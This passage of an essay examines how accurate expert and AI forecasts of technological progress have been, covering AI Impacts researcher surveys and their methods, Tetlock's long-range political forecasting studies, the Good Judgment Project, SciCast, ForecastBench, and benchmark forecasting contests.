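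Each forecast was a range, with a 5% chance, in the forecaster's view, that the true cost would fall below it and a 5% chance that it would fall above. A well-calibrated forecaster's ranges should therefore contain the true cost 90% of the time. The models did better than the experts overall, but both usually underestimated progress, and almost all of the technologies were cheaper in 2019 than either had forecast. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change in the energy industry, driven by government policy and markets. A model fitted to earlier data could not have predicted that change. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which is worrying because the experts had the worse record.

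This is compatible with the Japanese reviews, where energy topics often failed to arrive and cost was a common reason. Experts can be too hopeful about unproven technologies and still be too cautious about ones that are already spreading. Many of the Japanese topics depended on a new kind of plant or material becoming practical, such as large amorphous silicon solar cells that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. Meng and colleagues studied technologies that people were already building, where the question was how fast costs would fall.

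### Forecasts of clinical trials

Forecasts of a single study should be much easier, since the result arrives within a few years and the criteria for success are written down in advance. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, 2021), bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman's group tested this by asking 137 cancer specialists for the probability that each of five trials in their own specialty would meet its main goal.

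The specialists' mean forecast was a 34% chance of success, close to the 40% of trials that succeeded. But they could not tell which trials would succeed. Given one successful and one unsuccessful trial chosen at random, an individual specialist gave the successful one the higher probability only about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Combining the specialists' forecasts improved the score to 0.25 but did not help identify the successful trials.

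Large trials are a hard test of forecasting, because doctors are supposed to run them only when they are uncertain which treatment is better. Still, the result shows that a short forecast horizon and deep knowledge of a field don't guarantee useful forecasts. These specialists' forecasts would have been almost no help to a hospital preparing for the treatments most likely to work.

### Waiting for a quantum computer

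Quantum computing experts are still waiting for a quantum computer large enough to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that is secure because ordinary computers cannot factor very large numbers. Since 2019 Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed a few dozen specialists each year for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. They ask how likely it is that a machine able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours will exist in 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. Respondents choose from probability ranges, so the average answer is also a range.

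The specialists' average estimate of the chance that the machine would arrive within ten years was 17 to 31% in the 2023 report, 19 to 34% in 2024, and 28 to 49% in 2025. The estimate should rise a little each year even if nobody changes their mind, because each new ten-year window ends a year later. If a specialist spreads a 25% chance evenly over ten years, each year has a 2.5% chance, and moving the window by one year adds about that much. The rise of two or three points between 2023 and 2024 is therefore what we would expect if the specialists' dates had stayed the same. The rise of 9 to 15 points the following year is much too large for that, which means the specialists had brought their dates forward.

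The specialists had some reason to change their forecasts. In May 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million qubits (its basic units) could break RSA-2048 encryption in under a week. In 2019 he and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million, though for a machine that would finish in eight hours. The milestone came nearer because the task needed a smaller machine, and someone who tracked only the size of existing machines would have missed this. The panel of specialists also changes from year to year, so part of the jump in the forecasts may come from different people answering.

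### Which lessons apply to AI

These records don't show that experts are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. Progress on cancer metastasis took longer than experts expected and cheap energy came sooner, so a forecaster can't correct AI experts' dates by shifting them all by a fixed number of years.

The delays in transport and energy are a particularly poor guide to when an AI system will first solve a problem. Reviewers often attributed those delays to the cost of building things, but a new algorithm can be tested without replacing a country's power stations or roads. The delays are more relevant to when AI will be widely used, especially in robots and other machines that must be manufactured and installed.

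The problem of partial success should apply almost unchanged to forecasts about AI research. A statement such as "AI can carry out scientific research" has many parts, and some will come true years before others. Graders who may answer "partly" will be able to call it realised for most of that time. The panels neglected AI before 2010, and people who write questions about AI today may likewise be leaving out topics that are currently unfashionable.

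The cancer specialists' results probably apply to AI too, though this is less certain. AI researchers may know roughly how often new methods succeed without knowing which one will. Many AI experiments take days or weeks instead of years, so researchers who write down their predictions can find out how accurate their forecasts are sooner than oncologists can.

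## Surveys of AI researchers

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first widely cited survey of when AI researchers expect machines to match human abilities, in 2012 and 2013. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys, keeping most of the wording the same so that readers can compare answers from different years. In its latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. When the question was about occupations, the date was 2098.

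### The main surveys

Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and received 170 replies. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The choice of people to survey probably made these dates earlier, because 72 of the replies came from participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, and people who attend such conferences tend to think the goal is achievable. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance.

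AI Impacts and its academic collaborators sent their first survey to authors at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and surveyed the same conferences again in 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many questions, so most of those results are not directly comparable. The October 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

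The table shows the year by which each group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of each of two events. HLMI, in these surveys, requires machines to outdo human workers at every task. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom used the name HLMI for a much easier standard, machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, so their estimate of 2040 doesn't belong in the HLMI column.

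| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2022 and 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The 2024 dates come from a summary in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Portfolio gives the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, which differs too little from the paper's date to matter.

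The HLMI date hardly moved for six years. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier over the next fourteen months. The 2023 survey also added four venues, so part of the 13-year shift may come from asking different people. The FAOL date moved 26 years later between the first two surveys and then 48 years earlier in the third. Such large swings in both directions suggest that researchers have no firm view about events a century away.

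### From three answers to one curve

Each date in the table is the point where an averaged curve crosses 50%, and none is a typical researcher's answer. The averaging has some odd effects.

Each respondent's answers form three pairs of a year and a probability. Some respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the years. Others receive three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and supply the probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the analyst then fits a continuous curve to each person's answers and combines the curves.

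For the first step, AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers determine the exact shape. A computer searches for the pair that brings the curve *F* closest to the respondent's three probabilities *p* at the three times *t*, by making this sum as small as possible:

(*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

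For the second step, it takes each future year in turn and averages all the respondents' probabilities for that year.

Suppose there are only two respondents. The first gives a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66. The second gives the same probabilities for 15, 100 and 330 years. The simplest gamma curve, *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years to which the respondent assigns a 50% chance, fits both sets of answers almost exactly.

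| Years ahead | First respondent | Second respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 41 | 76% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% | 73% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after 41 years, well before the 60-year midpoint between the two respondents' own dates of 20 and 100 years. It reaches 10% after about five years, much closer to the first respondent's answer of three than to the second's fifteen. When people disagree strongly, the early part of an averaged curve depends mostly on those who expect the event soon.

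This matters for the real results because individual answers varied a lot in 2023, as AI Impacts noted. The combined forecast that year gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. That figure could come from thousands of researchers who each saw a small chance of HLMI by then, or from a minority who gave very early dates.

The gamma curves also can't represent a chance that HLMI will never exist. They always approach 100% eventually, so they misrepresent the view of a respondent who puts that chance at one in five. Müller and Bostrom did allow "never" as an answer, and about 16% of their respondents chose it when asked for the date by which HLMI would be 90% likely. Adamczewski points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement calls, and different choices would produce somewhat different dates from the same answers.

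### Why similar questions get different dates

An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, or one large task, so full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet the researchers' date for full automation was 69 years later than their date for HLMI in the 2023 survey, and 56 years later in the 2024 survey. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both questions are about whether machines *could* do the work.

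Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents give later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They point to two differences in the survey questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a respondent who fears a war or a ban may give a later date for FAOL. The FAOL question also follows a series of questions about particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. Someone who has just been thinking about what surgeons do will probably find it harder to imagine that every job can be automated. The HLMI question asks about "every task" without such examples, so a respondent may picture something closer to a very capable office assistant.

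The second explanation seems more important to measure, because it would mean that many people answer the HLMI question without taking "every" literally. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found other answers that are hard to reconcile with the definition. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI arrives. Mowshowitz thinks the gap should be zero years, since a machine that beats people at everything is already far ahead. That goes a little too far, because a machine could be far ahead at arithmetic and only just ahead at plumbing. But AI research is one of the tasks, so two years of research by machines better at it than people should give more than a 10% chance of a large lead.

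Either date could be the better guide to what researchers believe. People quote the HLMI date, 2042, far more often than 2098, perhaps because the earlier date makes a better headline. Citing only one date leaves out a 56-year gap between the answers of groups that should have held much the same views, since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

A smaller change in wording also shifts the forecasts. In 2016, respondents who were asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years away. Others were asked for the probability that HLMI would exist in 40 years. If both groups believed the same thing, the second group's median answer should have been about 50%, but it was 30%. AI Impacts found that people also gave later forecasts for most of the survey's narrower tasks and occupations when they were given a year and asked for a probability.

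Nobody has established why researchers give earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. People asked for a year may begin by imagining the event, which makes it seem more likely, while people asked for a probability may start from a low number and adjust upwards too little. AI Impacts combines both kinds of answer, so its published dates fall between the two. If it had asked only for years, all the HLMI dates in the table would probably be earlier.

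Some answers vary less between versions of a question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about human extinction or something similarly bad got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth. This consistency makes the answers easier to interpret as opinions that people actually hold, though they could still be wrong.

### Checking the milestones

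Forecasts of HLMI can't be scored yet, but the surveys also cover narrower milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry, and some of the dates forecast for those have passed. The 2016 survey covered 32 such tasks, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 39.

Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities graded the 2016 tasks in early 2023. He judged that AI had achieved ten of them, while the experts' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. Moving all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, so Levermore's test showed no sign of a general bias towards optimism or pessimism at that point.

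A score of 0.21 is respectable, but it doesn't show that the experts knew which tasks would come first. If ten of 32 tasks had happened, someone who answered 31% for every task would have got the same score. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, so the comparison is a little unfair to the experts. Still, their result resembles that of the cancer specialists, who had a fair idea of how many trials would succeed but almost no idea which ones.

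The record has become more mixed since then. The next table compares the median forecast date for eight of the 2016 tasks with what has happened.

| Task | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play the game Angry Birds as well as the best humans | 2019 | Late: no program had matched the best players |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | Roughly on time: the program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
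| Fold laundry as fast as a shop employee | about 2022 | Late: robots were much slower |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II, a strategy game | 2022 | Disputed: AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Early, but see below |
| Assemble any LEGO set with a general-purpose robot | 2024 | Late: no robot could do it |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Early: chatbots could do it by 2023 |
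| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Very early: DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 in 2025 |

Three of the eight tasks came clearly late and three came early, but these are selected examples, so the count is weak evidence about the full list. The late tasks mostly involved robots and had been expected within a few years, while the Putnam result came about 25 years before its median forecast date. Researchers in 2016 seem to have expected machines to do advanced mathematics only after nearly everything else.

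Several of these verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the task. AlphaStar beat almost everyone but did not reliably beat the best players, and the survey's wording required a program that learned what was happening from video of the screen. DeepSeek's model attempted the previous year's Putnam problems, using a great deal of computing time, and did not enter the contest itself. A strict grader could judge the StarCraft task late and the Putnam task unresolved.

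The Python task has caused the most confusion. Todd once argued in an article that researchers in the 2022 survey were badly out of touch because they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. GitHub had released Copilot, an AI programming assistant that could do this, to the general public in June 2022, the month the survey opened. In a later article, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that AI experts expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, though they did better than superforecasters.

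But the full question described a harder task, in which the system had to write code for a method such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Copilot's training data contained many copies of quicksort, so a respondent who read the question carefully could reasonably have thought that reproducing it didn't count. Others presumably skimmed the question and really were unaware of recent progress, but we can't work out from the answers alone how many respondents were in each group.

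The later surveys are hard to score because most of their median dates have not arrived. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance, by 2028, of building a payment-processing website and of fine-tuning a language model (training an existing one further for a particular purpose). Coding agents now do much of this work, so both milestones seem to be arriving earlier than forecast, although a grader would have to decide how much human checking the work can involve and still count as autonomous. As with any question that asks for a date, counting only the milestones already reached would make the forecasts look too late.

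Even with that caution, one forecast looks much too late. Researchers in the 2024 survey reportedly gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem. Less than two years later, AI systems had contributed to solutions of several such problems. The latest example listed in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have not settled the status of every claim, but if even one holds up, the median was off by about 28 years. On the simple curve used earlier, a median 29 years away implies about a 5% chance within the first two years, which is unlikely but possible. Still, this is a much bigger miss than the Python one, and harder to blame on the wording, since these respondents had already seen several years of rapid progress in language models.

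### Who answers, and who doesn't

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate has fallen with each survey, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024.

A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose only one in ten people invited to a survey reply, and 60% of them expect some event by 2040. The true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on what the other nine-tenths think. The extremes are implausible, but having many respondents doesn't solve the problem, because doubling the sample at the same response rate would hardly narrow that range.

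In 2023, Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias by comparing response rates between groups of researchers, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This makes bias from observable differences, such as where people work or how long ago they began publishing, less likely. But the comparison couldn't test whether people who think a lot about advanced AI are more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. If they are, and if they also expect advanced AI sooner than their colleagues do, the published dates are too early.

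The dates could also be too late. AI Impacts draws its sample from published papers, and the leading AI companies have been publishing less at these venues, so their researchers are probably under-represented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were clearly more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could bring about explosive growth in its own abilities. Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know more, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on rapid progress. Including more of them therefore might not make the forecasts more accurate.

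The two biases push in opposite directions, and no one knows how large either is. A contributor to a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, points out that missing replies interfere less with comparisons between questions. If keen respondents bring every date forward by about the same amount, the survey will still correctly show that researchers expect AI to write essays before it performs surgery. The argument is weaker for comparisons between years, because it requires the bias to stay constant, and the bias may have changed as fewer people replied and companies published less.

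### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

A researcher can be excellent at training neural networks without ever having to predict what the whole field will do in twenty years. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known special skill at forecasting and that few have thought at length about the long-term effects of AI. Respondents also have only a few minutes per question, with no discussion and no penalty for a careless answer.

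Expertise should still help with some questions. A researcher who trains robots knows why folding a shirt is difficult, and is better placed than most people to judge whether a new method will solve it next year. Expertise probably helps less with forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which depends on dozens of subfields and on how much companies spend. Many respondents work on a narrow problem within one of those subfields.

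Defenders of the surveys usually argue that they measure what researchers believe, which is worth knowing even if the beliefs are wrong. This is a good defence, though a limited one. Without surveys, a politician who wants to know whether experts take human-level AI seriously would have to rely on whichever professors appear in the newspapers. The AI Impacts series gives a figure based on hundreds or thousands of researchers. The surveys also show when people with direct experience of the technology have been surprised, as when their expected date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year.

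Two large revisions in the same direction also suggest that the 2022 respondents did not allow enough for fast progress. Extrapolating the trend would be a mistake, because the forecast date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier in under two and a half years and at that rate would soon be in the past.

Surveying researchers every year or two is also a slow way to track their beliefs. By the time AI Impacts published its latest results, the answers were more than 18 months old. The LEAP panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asks experts for new forecasts every month.

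There is little more recent evidence about AI researchers in general. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. About 22% said that artificial general intelligence (defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person) already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is far too small and loosely chosen to compare with the AI Impacts series, and the definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes.

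In that survey, about 66% of respondents thought AGI was already here or would be within five years, and 52% thought that reaching it takes a fundamental discovery. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views. Unless they think the discovery has already been made, these researchers are predicting a breakthrough by about 2031, but the survey did not ask them what it would be.

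## Forecasting tournaments and accuracy over long horizons

Researchers who answer a survey about AI seldom find out how accurate they were. In a forecasting tournament, organisers write many questions with fixed resolution criteria, competitors give a probability for each answer, and everyone gets a score on the same events. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe this as a fair way to find out which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics.

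The drawback is that organisers want results within a few years, so most tournament questions have short forecast horizons.

### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s, and reported the results for 284 experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked, for example, whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Each question had a fixed set of answers, so he could calculate what a random guesser would score.

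Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* showed that experts struggled to outperform people from other fields, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Reviewers often summarised the book as proof that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reply in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that it did not show this.

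Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, so the book mostly compares forecasts one or two years ahead with forecasts three to five years ahead, though people also cite it as evidence that forecasts more than five years ahead are worthless. Tetlock himself later wrote that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but when Luke Muehlhauser checked the scores for his Open Philanthropy review, the drop in accuracy between the two ranges was smaller than he had assumed.

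### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a four-year tournament under its ACE programme. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of these volunteers made about 199 events over two years.

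The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. Some received less than an hour of training in probability, which included advice to start from base rates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than an untrained control group's. This is a modest improvement, equivalent to lowering a score of 0.20 to about 0.18. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that working in teams also helped, because members could share information and question each other's reasoning.

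The project's best-known method was to select the top 2% of forecasters each year, call them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. In both years covered by *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters avoided the fall back towards average scores that would be expected if they had simply been lucky the year before. Working with unusually capable teammates may partly explain this.

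Finally, the project combined its volunteers' answers into a single forecast. Averaging cancels out random errors, but it can make the result too cautious. If five people each have a different piece of evidence for an event and each says 70%, someone who had all five pieces would probably say more than 70%. The project therefore moved its combined forecasts further from 50%. It also gave more weight to people with good records.

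According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a mid-ranked forecaster in the project scored about as well as someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time, a Brier score of 0.16. The best superforecasters and the project's combined forecasts came close to the score of someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time, about 0.07.

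Most of the forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, and few looked further than a year. According to an unpublished project report that Muehlhauser describes, ordinary volunteers could barely tell, about 375 days before a question closed, which events would happen. Superforecasters did much better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing.

Muehlhauser thinks these results are compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but a one-year record can't establish that. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that short-range practice could teach bad habits. People who answer many questions about the next few months learn that things usually change more slowly than they expect, which helps them forecast the next month but may mislead them about the next twenty years.

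### A test over 25 years

As a sideline to his main study, Tetlock also asked a few people about events 10 and 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates (nearly all of them countries) was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list, and also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would move or regions would break away. The last of the 25-year forecast periods ended in 2022.

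Tetlock and colleagues call these subjects slow-motion variables because they change rarely. They reasoned that nobody could name the American president 25 years ahead, but that somebody might know which countries were moving towards nuclear weapons. They counted people as specialists if they had worked professionally on the subject. That gave them four nuclear specialists in 1988, and eleven in 1997 along with nine specialists in borders and secession.

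The table compares their Brier scores with those of the other forecasters and two simple methods. The base-rate method gives every candidate the same probability, equal to the share that changed in the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Forecast horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
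| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. When specialists put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't simply giving every country a high probability. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea followed in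 2006.

Specialists in borders and secession had no such advantage. They and the other forecasters did equally well, and both beat the two simple methods.

All the scores get worse as the horizon lengthens, partly because more of the events have time to happen, which makes the questions harder even for the base-rate method. A fairer measure of skill is the share of that method's error that the forecasters removed. On nuclear weapons, the specialists removed about two-thirds of it at ten years and half at 25. On borders, forecasters removed about a third at five and ten years but only around a tenth at 25.

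Forecasts about nuclear weapons show a similar pattern on a second measure, which is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened within 25 years than to one that didn't. The specialists did so about 97% of the time and the others about 89%, according to the scores in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article. The cancer specialists who forecast clinical trials scored only 52% on this measure, though their forecasts covered a far shorter period.

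These figures come from very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' 25-year success depends on 15 people's judgments about three countries. The base-rate method is also easy to beat, because it assigns Sweden and Pakistan the same probability of testing a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose easy questions from a calm period of history.

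Two of their other findings matter for forecasting rare breakthroughs. First, people raise their probabilities too little when forecasting over longer periods. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range probabilities than this formula does. Second, averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, probably because individual errors were largest there.

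Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize forecasters who dismiss an event that then happens. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because it didn't happen, but they would have scored worse if it had. The Brier score penalizes such mistakes fairly lightly. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% gets a penalty of 0.81, and one who gave it 1% gets 0.98. Under the logarithmic score, which is −ln(*p*) for an event that happens, the penalties are 2.3 and 4.6, so the more dismissive forecaster does twice as badly. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes, and the same reasoning applies to breakthroughs that most people dismiss.

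I would expect the 25-year result to transfer poorly to discoveries.

A nuclear test requires a large state programme that outsiders can partly observe, and several countries had already tested nuclear weapons. The specialists were judging which country would be next, whereas someone forecasting an AI breakthrough has to judge whether anyone can achieve it at all.

### SciCast

SciCast was a prediction market for questions about science and technology, built by researchers at George Mason University and funded by an IARPA programme called ForeST that ran from June 2013 to June 2015. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports more than 10,000 participants and more than 700 questions. The questions included when somebody would demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna and what Google's smart glasses would cost.

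Participants spent points to move the market's probability. Bigger moves required more points and earned more if they proved right, so people with good records accumulated points and gained more influence over the forecasts.

Participants could also link questions. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts* (2014) uses the example of honeybees and cherries. Suppose that traders put the chance of a poor cherry harvest at 60% if many bee colonies die and 20% if they don't (the numbers here are invented). If heavy bee losses have a 30% chance, the chance of a poor harvest is

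0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%.

If bad news then raises the chance of heavy losses to 80%, the market recalculates the harvest probability as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52%, even if no one trades on the cherry harvest. Links like this suit research, where one result often makes another more likely. A trader could link a laboratory demonstration to a later product, and the product's forecast would change as soon as the demonstration succeeded.

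SciCast's accuracy is harder to judge. IARPA reports that independent testers found it beat existing benchmarks by "up to 40%", but does not name the benchmarks or give a Brier score. The 40% figure describes the best comparison, and the average may have been much lower. Since the programme lasted two years, its results provide little evidence about forecasting research that takes a decade.

### AI systems as forecasters

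Language models can now answer forecasting questions far more cheaply than a team of people. The main test of their accuracy is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half the questions are about data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

Superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems in October 2025, when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger published *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from theirs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

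The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered the questions once, in July 2024. The Institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute lists the same weakness as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

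For the market questions, the tournament also gives forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date. He found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none clearly beat it, after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage, since the later price reflects ten more days of news. But it suggests that much of the systems' accuracy on these questions comes from market traders. Without the price, ForecastBench's own simpler models did little better than answering 50% every time. Most questions about future breakthroughs have no active market to supply such a price.

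Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, on 5 September 2026, ahead of hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. In February Metaculus had projected that AI systems would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The Cup does not show whether they have done so, because the professionals are a selected group whom Metaculus uses for a separate comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens recent Cup results to exhibition matches. With only about fifty questions in a season, luck can also determine the order of the top entrants.

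Both tests cover only short horizons. Cup questions resolve within a season, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The 25-year study tested only people, so Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats long-range forecasting by AI as an open question.

In principle, AI could let researchers test long-range forecasting without waiting decades for the results. They could take a model trained only on data from before a certain year, ask it to forecast the following decades, and score its answers immediately. This is a backtest, which means testing a forecasting method on past data using only what was known at the time. It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the model and any documents it searches. Such leaks are common enough that *AI forecasting in 2026*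 advises against trusting the papers that use backtests to claim that language models match the best human forecasters.

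## Tournaments and panels on AI progress

Since 2021, forecasters have also competed to predict how fast AI will improve. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge than most technology forecasts because organisers can check the score on a fixed date. Most have turned out too low. Forecasts about other things, such as public opinion or company spending, have a more mixed record.

### Steinhardt's contest

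In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
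| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Performance improved more slowly than they expected only on the fourth benchmark, which tests robustness.

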